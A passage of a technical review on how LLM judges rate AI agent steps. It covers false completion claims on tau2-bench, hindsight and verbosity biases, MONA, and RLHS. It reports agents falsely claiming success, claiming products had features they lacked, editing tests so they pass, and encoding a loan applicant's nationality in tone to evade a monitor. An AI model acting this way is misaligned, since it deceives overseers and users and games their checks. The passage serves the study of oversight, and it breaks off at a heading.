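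Advani used 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that checks the final database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended in a false report of success. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had. False reports of success made up nearly half of the failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom was the only set of tasks that worked that way, so other differences may explain the gap.

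Five judges then judged whether the agent had completed the task in about 300 of these runs and gave a confidence for each verdict. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Judge | Full run | Closing message removed | All agent text removed |
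|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges slightly, but with roughly 200 runs in each comparison the standard error is about 0.04, so most of these differences could be chance. The judges were still not good at the task when the agent's words were hidden, or when they were given a checklist or a sceptical prompt saying that agents sometimes falsely claim completion. AUROC depends only on how the judge ranks the runs, so a prompt that merely made judges stricter would leave it unchanged. The result therefore fits the conclusion of *Gaming the Judge* about warnings.

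Sonnet reached only 0.632 even when the prompt contained the task's full specification, including the list of expected actions. Advani concludes that the judges had the information but failed to use it.

The judges also rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't finish. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs with confident completion language scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with an admission. It's reasonable for a judge to be more certain of a failure that the agent admits. But if these scores were used as a training signal, they would reward an agent more for a false report than for an honest one.

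Those runs differed in their actions too, so the gap isn't purely an effect of wording. In a small controlled test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest admissions as confident reports of success and left the tool calls unchanged. When GPT-4o and Sonnet judged the runs, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 (24%).

Advani trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs from runs with known outcomes, and it did much better than the judges. On new tasks it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of its flags were false alarms. Its accuracy fell below 0.70 when it moved between airline and retail tasks. It also depends on how agents currently phrase things, so it is better suited to auditing runs than to serving as a reward, which an agent could learn to satisfy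 by changing its phrasing.

An agent's closing message describes the whole run, and a judge that rates each step would see it only at the last step. But agents make similar claims during the run, and a false claim at step 6 remains in the history that the judge reads at step 7.

### Grading from records the agent didn't write

A judge can fail because it overlooks evidence in its prompt, as Advani found, or because the prompt doesn't contain the evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes missing evidence as a limit on any judge that only reads what it receives, since files, database records and application state may contradict text that looks complete.

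*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly edited a website to raise sign-ups from simulated visitors, and an evaluator accepted or rejected each change. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes brought none. A strong judge evaluated 18 of these rounds. It saw the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up figures. It accepted 4 of the 10 changes that brought no improvement and rejected 3 of the 8 that did. On a second task, where the judge could check every requirement in the files, it made no such errors. The contrast suggests that a better judge can't make up for missing evidence, though there were only three repetitions per condition.

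Records can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. Sign-ups rose when the agent removed the email verification step, so an evaluator using the number of sign-ups would have approved the change. The judge rejected it because it would admit unverified accounts, and a site owner might well prefer the judge's decision.

Several systems now gather evidence beyond the agent's account:

- In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge with unresolved questions sends a second model into the live application to inspect it, with instructions not to complete or repair the task.
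- A different system with the same name, *VeriCUA* (2026), caught an agent that had recorded three clips when the user wanted one video. Two other judges had passed the run, but the application's media store contained all three.
- *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) rebuilds the shopping cart from the recorded tool results and uses a judge only for questions that the records can't settle, such as the quality of a reply.

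Such records also help keep judges from rejecting good work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases where judges rejected successful runs because the change, such as a deleted database entry, didn't appear on the screen.

All of these systems examine a finished run or the result of a change. A step judge under MONA can use only records from before the action. It could use them to catch an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened, but not to determine whether the agent's next edit will work.

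### Three ways to use a rationale in step ratings

Hiding the rationale suits steps that are easy to understand on their own, such as running the failing test. It works less well for exploration, where an action often doesn't reveal its purpose. The designer also has to remove the rationales of earlier steps, or a false claim about the discount code will influence the next rating. Even then, an agent can put its explanation in a code comment or a file name.

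A second option is to rate the action without the rationale, giving $J_0$, and then with it, giving $J_1$. The designer can limit how much the words are worth by setting a cap $c$:

$$J = J_0 + \max\left(-c,\ \min(c,\ J_1 - J_0)\right)$$

With a cap of 1, the seasonal price file that went from 4 to 8 and a guessed edit whose false claim took it from 4 to 7 get the same score, 5. The cap limits what the agent can gain from misleading text, but it also discards most of the value of a good explanation. The difference $J_1 - J_0$ is more useful for finding the steps where the stated reasons change the score most, so that a person or a further check can examine them.

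The two ratings should come from separate conversations, since an earlier score in the prompt can bias the later one toward it. Yin and colleagues' results on invented citations also suggest that keeping a cue out of the first judgment is better than correcting for it afterwards. Of 106 errors that Claude Opus 4.6 made without a safeguard, a warning before the judgment fixed 62, while asking the model to critique its verdict fixed 28. The critique often correctly identified the citation as invented but still reported no bias in the verdict.

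The third option is to check each claim against what the agent had observed before it acted. Suppose the agent changes the expected total from 95 to 90 and gives three reasons: it has read the discount file, the file contains a current discount of 5, and the edit will make the test correct. The log can confirm that the agent opened the file. The file may show that the discount has expired, which contradicts the second claim. The third claim is a prediction, so the judge has to assess it without counting the agent's statement as evidence. The judge would then read the action, the confirmed facts and the contradiction without the agent's tone.

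Some claims can't be settled from the available records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented case in which an agent's signed log lists three external emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. Even an untampered log can be incomplete, but other users share the account, so the records don't show who sent the fourth email. The correct finding is "undecidable", and a checker that must answer true or false would have to guess.

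The checker is usually a language model too, and it may not follow the evidence even when it has access to it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge confirmed that a database migration had succeeded but still deferred to a false note attributed to an expert. It may therefore help to show the checker one claim at a time, reworded neutrally and without the rest of the rationale. An agent can also mislead with only true claims by leaving out an inconvenient fact, so the judge still needs the relevant observations alongside the checked claims.

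An auditor could choose between these options by adapting the design of *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026). One version of its judge gets the screens and files but none of the agent's reasoning or code, and another gets the reasoning and code but can't inspect the screens or files. For a step judge, the auditor would have the judge rate labelled steps from the observations alone, then with the original rationale, and then with checked claims. Each set should include the same actions with both honest and misleading reasons. If checked claims help the judge recognise useful exploration and the misleading reasons no longer change which action it ranks first, the extra calls are worth making. If not, hiding the rationale is safer for training, even though the judge will undervalue some good steps.

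## Whether to show the judge what happened after the action

A record that ends before an action doesn't show how the action turned out. Suppose the agent in the shop example changes the discount code on a guess, and the failing test then passes. A judge that sees the passing test might rate the edit 9, although it would have rated the same edit 4 without seeing the result. The extra five points could be a reward for luck, or a fair correction if the judge had missed why the edit was right.

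Hindsight leakage occurs when a judge meant to rate an action before its results are known receives information about those results. MONA rules this out, while several newer training methods deliberately show the judge the results.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make once they know a result. Hindsight bias makes the result seem to have been predictable. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave readers an account of a historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those readers judged that ending to have been more likely than other readers did. Outcome bias is people letting the result affect how they rate a decision. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had people evaluate decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, and found that people rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well.

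A judge with hindsight bias would claim that the agent could have known its edit to the discount code would work, while one with outcome bias might accept that the edit was a guess and still rate it 9 because the test passed. The closest match to outcome bias in the usual list of judge biases is "fallacy oversight", which Lukassen and colleagues describe as ignoring errors in the reasoning and looking only at whether the final result is correct.

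An auditor can test a judge for hindsight bias and outcome bias by attaching an invented success, then an invented failure, to the same step. For each version, the judge estimates how likely success was given what the agent knew and, in a separate conversation, rates how good the action was. The judge has hindsight bias if its estimate changes with the result, and outcome bias if only its rating changes.

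### What a visible result does to the rating

Suppose an action has a 70% chance of success, and the judge rates it 0.85 after a success and 0.35 after a failure. The average rating is

$$0.7 \times 0.85 + 0.3 \times 0.35 = 0.70$$

so on average the action gets the rating it deserves. These invented numbers fit a simple rule. If $q$ is the chance of success, $o$ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and $w$ is the weight the judge gives to the result, then

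$$J = (1-w)\,q + w\,o$$

with $w = 0.5$. The result adds noise with a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, or about 0.23 here. Under the same rule, an action with a 60% chance of success gets 0.80 or 0.30. It outranks the better action whenever it succeeds and the better one fails, which happens in 18% of comparisons. Training can average this noise out, but it needs more runs to do so.

Tampering with the result is a bigger problem because it doesn't average out. If the agent can make the 70% action look successful every time, the action's average rating rises from 0.70 to 0.85 with no improvement in the work. Changing the expected total in the test from 95 to 90 has no chance of fixing the shop, so a judge rating it in advance should give it 0. Once the judge sees the test pass, the rule gives 0.5, more than the average rating for an honest repair with a 40% chance of success.

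### How results reach a step judge

Results can enter the judge's prompt by accident, usually because the designer built it from a finished log.

| Route | In the shop example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The next observation | The prompt includes the test output that followed the edit | Save the prompt before the action runs, and compare it with the one the judge receives |
| Later steps in the log | The judge reads the whole run and then rates step 6 | Take two runs that diverge after step 6, and confirm that the prompts for step 6 are identical |
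| A final success mark | A file name or data field contains "passed" | Reverse the mark, rebuild the prompt and look for any difference |
| Training labels derived from outcomes | The judge learned to give high ratings to steps from runs that passed | Trace the labels, then test the judge on bad steps that led to a pass and good steps that led to a failure |

The first three checks compare prompts, so they need no calls to the judge and give a definite answer. The last check is harder because the results are in the judge's weights. A judge trained on runs in which editing the test made it pass could rate such edits highly even when its prompt shows no result.

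Labels derived from outcomes are also less precise for agents than for mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge final outcomes, then tested whether they could find the first wrong step. The training helped less on agent tasks than on mathematics. The paper attributes this to agent runs often failing through a missing action or unproductive exploration, with no single invalid step.

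Some methods use the result directly. *RELACE* (2026) estimates each action's credit by computing the probability the agent's model assigns to the action with and without the run's final observation in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues advise against building step rewards from outcome information in any form. A judge trained on old outcomes and then frozen is less of a concern, since the result of the current action can't change that action's rating. But if the designer keeps retraining the judge on the agent's new runs, tampering in one run can raise ratings in later ones.

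Deleting the success mark doesn't help if someone wrote the rest of the text knowing the result. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured this problem in tests of diagnostic agents. Four language models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They were right in 25.4% of cases when they read information reconstructed from the patient's arrival at hospital, 39.7% when they read a summary of the kind benchmarks use, and 45.3% when they read the history from the discharge notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version lowered all the scores but left the gaps about the same size. These gaps are an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records lacked the conversation a doctor would have had with the patient.

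An agent's log can have the same fault. If a model summarizes steps 1 to 5 after the run, it may leave out the dead ends and keep the one observation that turned out to matter. Writing each summary before the next action avoids this.

The result may also be in the judge's training data. *HindsightBench* (2026) describes models that use information about later events when asked to reason about a decision made at an earlier date. A step judge could similarly rate an agent's work on a public software bug using a fix that appeared in its training data. Comparing the judge's accuracy on tasks from before and after its training cutoff would reveal this. The agent can't influence what the judge learned in training, so this problem is more likely to distort an audit than to help the agent manipulate its ratings.

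### Tests of hindsight in language models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. Hindsight bias was one of the 30, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which ran a more detailed test on current models.

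Jhang used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and first asked a model to estimate how likely an outcome was. In separate conversations, Jhang told the model that the outcome had happened and asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone. Half of these prompts included an instruction to set the outcome aside.

With that instruction, the estimates fell slightly below the original predictions for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings. The statistical lower bound on the drop ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the setup. Removing the instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 for Gemini at its higher setting. Jhang doesn't identify the cause of the drop, which could be the wording of the retrospective question or the models' familiarity with the public test items.

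All these shifts are smaller than 5 points, the smallest effect that Jhang had decided in advance would matter. This suggests that current models have little hindsight bias about simple events when told to ignore the outcome. But Jhang cites a study of clinical timelines by Matsuura and colleagues that did find shifts consistent with hindsight bias, so the result may not extend to long, technical records. The models were also estimating probabilities rather than rating actions, and a judge that estimates probabilities well could still rate a lucky guess highly.

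Jhang points out that telling a model to ignore information differs from withholding it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For a step judge, withholding the outcome is usually also easier, because the pipeline can call the judge before the action runs.

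### Past cases with recorded decisions

A designer who hides the result of the current action might still show the judge similar past cases. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such cases affect a decision. A model read a refund or claims policy, a borderline request, and three past cases. The researchers changed either the decisions recorded for those cases or their facts.

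In one example, a customer asked for a refund on a game after playing for three hours, but the policy guaranteed refunds only under two hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts when it appeared next to three near-copies marked as denied. It approved the request all six times when the same three cases were marked as approved. Over 65 requests, changing the marks from denied to approved raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

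The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. This may be because a customer who has played for three hours looks worse beside customers who played for less than two. The effect was about equally strong on requests that human annotators would have approved and on those they would have denied, so it wasn't simply moving the model toward the right answer.

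This study didn't measure hindsight leakage, because the recorded decisions were about other requests, not results of the one being decided. It also used borderline requests, which are the easiest to sway, and past cases that were near-copies of them. In a separate run with past cases built from a different request, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points instead of 43.

A step judge that reads "similar edit, run passed" may well respond the same way. If the stored cases come from the agent being trained, a faked success could raise the ratings of similar actions in later runs. An auditor should reverse the recorded results in one test and change the facts in another, since the two effects can partly cancel each other out.

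### Approval from running a frozen policy onward

To get reliable approval without rewarding the agent for its own later steps, a designer might have a frozen model finish the task after each action and use the resulting score as the approval for that action. The agent being trained never acts in the continuation, so it can't coordinate with its future self.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a two-step loan task. The agent first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The agent then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so an agent that hid nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor detecting it would score higher.

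Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent whose summaries never named the applicant's nationality but described identical finances more or less favourably depending on it. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced this agent's performance. The same change made almost no difference to an agent trained with MONA and approval from a language-model rater.

When approval was based on the frozen model's score, the hack returned even though training was still myopic. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which the frozen model followed in its decisions. Freezing the second model had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with itself, but the agent still earned more approval for summaries that steered the frozen model.

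In a further analysis, ordinary reinforcement learning with a frozen decision-maker first found a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later found a better one that needed more. Some hacking in this task is therefore possible without a cooperating partner, and this is the kind a frozen continuation can most easily reintroduce.

An auditor can safely use repeated continuations of this kind to label steps, because the agent gains nothing from the estimate. But using the same estimate as a reward reinforces whatever the agent does to raise the score.

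### The case for showing results

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that advance ratings have a flaw of their own, because the system being rated can influence the rater's forecast. In slightly simplified notation, they compare two values:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s)\right]$$

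$U(s)$ is how well things are expected to go for the user if the true state of the world is $s$. In the foresight value, $s$ comes from the evaluator's beliefs $b$, which depend on $z$, the evaluator's state of mind after the conversation. A misleading assistant can raise this value by changing those beliefs. In the hindsight value, $s$ comes from a world model $P$ that doesn't depend on the conversation, so misleading claims can't influence it, even if it is inaccurate.

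The main experiment trained shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the simulated customer could not. In ordinary training, the customer gave feedback straight after the conversation. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a language model first simulated the result of the purchase, such as whether the television had the required resolution, and the customer then gave feedback.

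When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose but their true benefit fell below zero, and the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on simulated hindsight (RLHS), both satisfaction and true benefit rose. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Right after the conversation, satisfaction was nearly equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback assistant and 3.69 for the RLHS assistant. After people learned what they had bought, satisfaction dropped to 2.65 for the immediate-feedback assistant but was 3.71 for the RLHS assistant. The share of buyers who regretted their purchase was 64% with the immediate-feedback assistant and 23% with the RLHS assistant.

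The effect on sycophancy, measured on a separate benchmark, was much smaller. The sycophancy score (lower is better) was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after RLHS. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about false claims than about flattery in general. It also covered only advice in short conversations, not long series of actions.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on judging single steps. They used JEV, a model that returns a score instead of text, to rate every action of a small agent in two text environments, the simulated household ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. JEV received either the run up to the action or the whole run, with any labels of success removed. They then trained the agent with GRPO, adding these scores to the usual outcome reward. The table gives the trained agent's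 success rate.

| What the judge saw | What it answered | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step scores, outcome reward only | | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Run up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Run up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, then took it out and heated it. JEV gave 0.79 for placing the cold mug and 0.20 for opening the microwave when it saw only the steps so far. Adding only the next observation worsened both scores, to 0.90 and 0.18, while showing the whole run improved them to 0.60 and 0.76. A designer who shows the judge one further observation may therefore leak information about the outcome without making the scores more accurate.

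The question the judge was asked mattered as much as how much of the run it saw. When JEV saw the whole run and predicted whether it would succeed, actions that completed a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing, because every step in a run has the same outcome. When JEV instead assessed whether each action had helped, the gap was 0.36.

These results have limits. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper. Each average covers three evaluations of the same trained agent, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Scoring actions in advance also provided much of the gain over outcome rewards alone. The environments check success themselves, so the agents had little chance to fake a result.

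Showing the judge the whole run doesn't remove every bias either. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a judge that saw the full run still approved 81% of the actions in which an agent merely listed what it was carrying (*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*).

### When each argument holds

The rule for a visible result can be extended to compare the two risks. Let $B$ be the amount by which persuasive text raises the judge's forecast, and $m$ the amount by which the agent can raise the apparent success rate above the true one. The average ratings are then

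$$\text{result hidden: } q + B \qquad\qquad \text{result shown: } q + (1-w)B + w\,m$$

When both terms are positive, showing the judge the result reduces the average error if $m$ is smaller than $B$. With $w = 0.5$ and $B = 0.20$, showing a result the agent can't influence reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.10. If the agent can raise the apparent success rate by $m = 0.35$, the error instead rises to 0.275.

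RLHS fits the first case because its shopping assistant could mislead the customer but couldn't change a television's resolution. The loan task fits the second because the agent's summary was an input to the process that produced the score. An agent that edits code is often closer to the loan task, since it can change the tests, logs and files later used to check whether it succeeded. Here $m$ can also grow during training, as the agent finds ways to prepare a good-looking result several steps ahead.

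Farquhar and colleagues regard sycophancy as single-step reward hacking and would rather address it with better oversight than by showing the judge the results. They say MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend more monitoring first. They think MONA is most valuable when measurements of the outcome are imperfect and overseers can't be confident in their evaluations of the agent's steps.

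Liang and colleagues' use of simulated results suggests a compromise for step judges, though neither group tested it on agents. Before the action runs, a separate model could read the saved state and the proposed action, but not the agent's rationale, and predict several possible results. The step judge would then use those predictions to rate the action. Because the judge would see nothing observed after the action, the agent couldn't raise its rating by tampering with later evidence, but it could still mislead the predicting model through comments and file names.

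## Length and apparent thoroughness in code edits and tool calls

Length alone can raise a judge's rating of a step, so a comment or file name can sway the judge by making the step longer as well as by what it claims. This verbosity bias applies to more than words in agent work, because an agent can also add code, tool calls and whole steps. A designer can cancel position bias by swapping the order of two actions, but verbosity bias is harder to cancel because some of the extra material is useful.

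### When extra material helps

The shop example shows how the same kind of addition can be either useful or empty.

| What grows | Useful | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | It names the expired discount that justifies the edit | It describes the same edit three times |
| Code change | Three functions contain the same error, and the agent fixes all three | The agent rewrites a working function to change one line |
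| Comments and tests | A new test covers a basket with two discounts | Ten new tests cover the same basket |
| Searches | A second query tries the discount's internal name after the first found nothing | The agent sends the first query again |
| Steps | The agent reruns the tests after another edit | The agent reruns the tests with nothing changed |

Agents produce a lot of padding. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared successful patches from 28 systems with the developers' own fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The median system's patches contained 122% more changes than the developers' fixes, and asking for a minimal patch hardly helped. In SlopCodeBench, an experiment reviewed in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own solutions, and the code became more verbose in most runs. Instructions about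 quality reduced the initial verbosity but not how fast it grew.

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao et al., 2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many tool calls to answer. It classed 68% of the calls as removable, meaning the agent could have skipped them or merged them with a neighbouring call without breaking the chain of evidence behind its answer. Calls that brought no new information were the most common kind of waste and the least harmful. Repeated calls and clues the agent never followed up were more closely associated with wrong answers.

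These labels depend on hindsight, though. A search that found nothing is removable once the run is over, but it may have been sensible to try. A step judge that rates calls in advance should rate some removable calls highly.

The right amount of searching also depends on the task. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model should stop searching early in casual chat, while a medical diagnosis can justify a long search for a small reduction in error. The judge's prompt therefore has to state how much an extra search is worth, or the judge will apply its own standard.

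### Code that changes nothing

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested judges on code with irrelevant additions. They took 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem. After removing all comments, they made one of six changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour. Six judges then decided from the task and the code whether each solution was correct.

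Four of the changes added comments that described the author as an expert, called the code correct, described the author as inexperienced, or misdescribed the task. The other two replaced variable names with random 24-letter strings or inserted a working function that the program never called.

The single unused function shifted accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. The two-word comment "correct code" had a much larger effect. With it, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 42% of the wrong Python solutions instead of 17%, and GPT-4o accepted 49% instead of 37%.

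But larger amounts of unused code had a clearer effect. Moon and colleagues added up to eight unused functions to the Python solutions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge them.

| Unused functions | Length of wrong solutions, relative to the original | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
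| 4 | 2.8 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 4.1 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 5.4 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

With six functions, the judge accepted more correct and more wrong solutions, but the increase was larger for the wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 43 to 33 percentage points, so the judge became worse at separating correct solutions from wrong ones as well as more lenient.

Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity. The inserted functions were correct solutions to other problems, so they may also have looked like competent work. Acceptance also rose when variables were renamed and the random names grew from 2 to 48 letters, which is some evidence that length has an effect without extra functions. When Gemini wrote test cases before its verdict, one unused function still raised its acceptance of wrong Python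 solutions by 5.2 points, compared with 6.7 under the ordinary prompt. Writing test cases also lowered its accuracy on unedited code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

These verdicts were on complete short programs and came from judges that are now old. A step judge usually reads a change to a larger project and rates how useful and correct the change is. An unused function makes such a change slightly worse because someone has to maintain it, so even an unchanged rating would be a little too high.

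### Credit for visible effort

Judges can also reward activity that doesn't help with the task. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges compare pairs of agent trajectories. On tasks where the tools were irrelevant, the judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls to one that answered directly. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias" but don't report how often it occurred. Length probably doesn't explain it, because the better and worse trajectories for those tasks had almost the same average length. The judges also tended to give credit for retrying after an error, even when the agent repeated exactly the call that had failed.

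Visible effort is a poor guide to whether an agent succeeded. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a web-search benchmark on Korean topics, GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 searches in failed attempts and 7.1 in successful ones, and most other models showed the same pattern. Harder questions probably cause both more searching and more failure, so this doesn't mean searching does harm. Raising the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4.

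*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents and found a rank correlation of −0.83 between accuracy and the share of consecutive queries that were nearly identical. The number of search turns was a less reliable guide, since Kimi K2.6 reached 69.2% accuracy with 27 turns. Six agents are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a judge should check whether a search is new before considering how many searches the agent has run.

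In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges labelled each step +1, 0 or −1. They struggled to tell a necessary exhaustive search (+1) from acceptable exploration (0) and a redundant attempt (−1). Their accuracy on steps was also 4 to 13 points lower on the longest quarter of the runs. This may be because longer runs contain harder steps, but padding earlier in a run could also make later steps harder to judge.

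### Adding material without adding value

A perturbation test for length needs an addition that leaves the program's behaviour, or the agent's information, unchanged.

The auditor can pad a code edit with an unused function or a comment that repeats the line below it, then confirm that the program still behaves the same. To test explanations, the auditor can use the design from *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which keeps the code identical and attaches a long self-justifying note to one of two candidates. To test tool calls, the auditor can have the judge rate an exact repeat of an earlier call that would return the same result. BabelJudge's padded-trajectory test does something similar for whole runs.

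Distinct calls are harder to classify, because a new result may still be uninformative. *ToolGate* (2026) uses a probe that makes the agent commit to an answer before and after each call. If the answer stays the same, the call had no immediate effect. A controller that screened proposed calls cut them from 2.73 to 1.02 per task, mostly by removing calls that had no immediate effect. But the probe can miss delayed value. The agent might give the same answer after locating the discount file, even though it had to locate the file before reading it. Continuing many runs with and without the call would be a better check, but it would take more compute.

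The auditor also needs pairs in which the longer version is better, because otherwise a judge that always picks the shorter one would pass the test. *Judging the Judges* used both kinds of pair with written answers. Three judges favoured answers with added filler, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude scored −0.12 and GPT-4o was close to zero. When the shorter answer was missing real content, all five judges chose the complete one in 88 to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore tell filler from substance, and subtracting points for length would have made their verdicts worse.

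### Correcting ratings for length

Length correction began with comparisons of chat answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression to a judge's preferences, then predicts which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) applies the idea to scores of individual answers by estimating the effect of length and setting it to zero.

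For a step judge, the auditor can fit

$$J_i = \alpha + \beta v_i + \gamma \log L_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $J_i$ is the rating of step $i$, $v_i$ its true value and $L_i$ its length. $v_i$ could be the share of continuations that succeed after the step. The logarithm gives every doubling of length the same effect, and $\gamma$ measures how much length raises the rating among steps of equal value. The corrected rating is

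$$J_i^{c} = J_i - \hat\gamma \log\frac{L_i}{L_0}$$

with $\hat\gamma$ the fitted value and $L_0$ a reference length.

If the auditor leaves out $v_i$, the slope on length becomes $\gamma + \beta\delta$ on average, where $\delta$ is how fast true value rises with log length. With invented values of $\gamma = 0.05$, $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the correction would be twice as large as it should be, and half of it would remove credit for better work. A noisy estimate of $v_i$ fixes only part of this error. The problem does arise for chat answers, since *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that length affects verdicts mainly through the amount of information in the answer.

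Even a regression that includes true value can mislead if the auditor fits it only on padded steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of a step's length through padding raises its rating by about 0.07, which gives $\hat\gamma = 0.10$. The shop agent can open only the discount file, with a 0.5 chance of eventual success, or also open the price list and the tax rules, with a 0.6 chance. The second proposal is four times as long because it gives a reason for each file.

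Suppose the judge takes the purpose of the extra files into account and rates the shorter proposal 0.50 and the longer one 0.60, which are their true values. With the shorter proposal as the reference length, the correction subtracts $0.10 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$ from the longer one's rating. That lowers it to 0.46, below the shorter proposal's 0.50, so an agent trained on the corrected ratings would learn to skip the extra files.

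The correction would have been right if the judge had added the same bonus to useful length as to padding, rating the longer step 0.74 instead of 0.60. The auditor can tell which of these two judges they have from labelled steps with useful additions, but not from padded steps. If the bonus differs between useful additions and padding, no single value of $\gamma$ works for both, and the designer needs a penalty for padding specifically.

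Under a length correction, an agent could still write a claim such as "correct code", which adds almost no length, or split one long action into several short ones.

### Limits on length

A hard limit on words or changed lines is easy to enforce and has no fitted parameters. But it doesn't reduce the judge's bias toward length below the limit, so an agent can pad every step up to it. If a repair needs more room, the agent has to split it across several steps or leave part of it out.

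Luo and colleagues show that shortening patches carelessly can lose correct repairs. Prompts and other existing methods made patches smaller but lost between 49 and 217 solved issues across four repair systems. A model trained specifically to shorten patches cut the average excess over the developers' fixes from 242% to 4%, and each system solved at least as many issues as before. Shorter patches could therefore still be correct, but producing them took a tool that could separate the changes a repair needed from the rest.

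### Charging for each call

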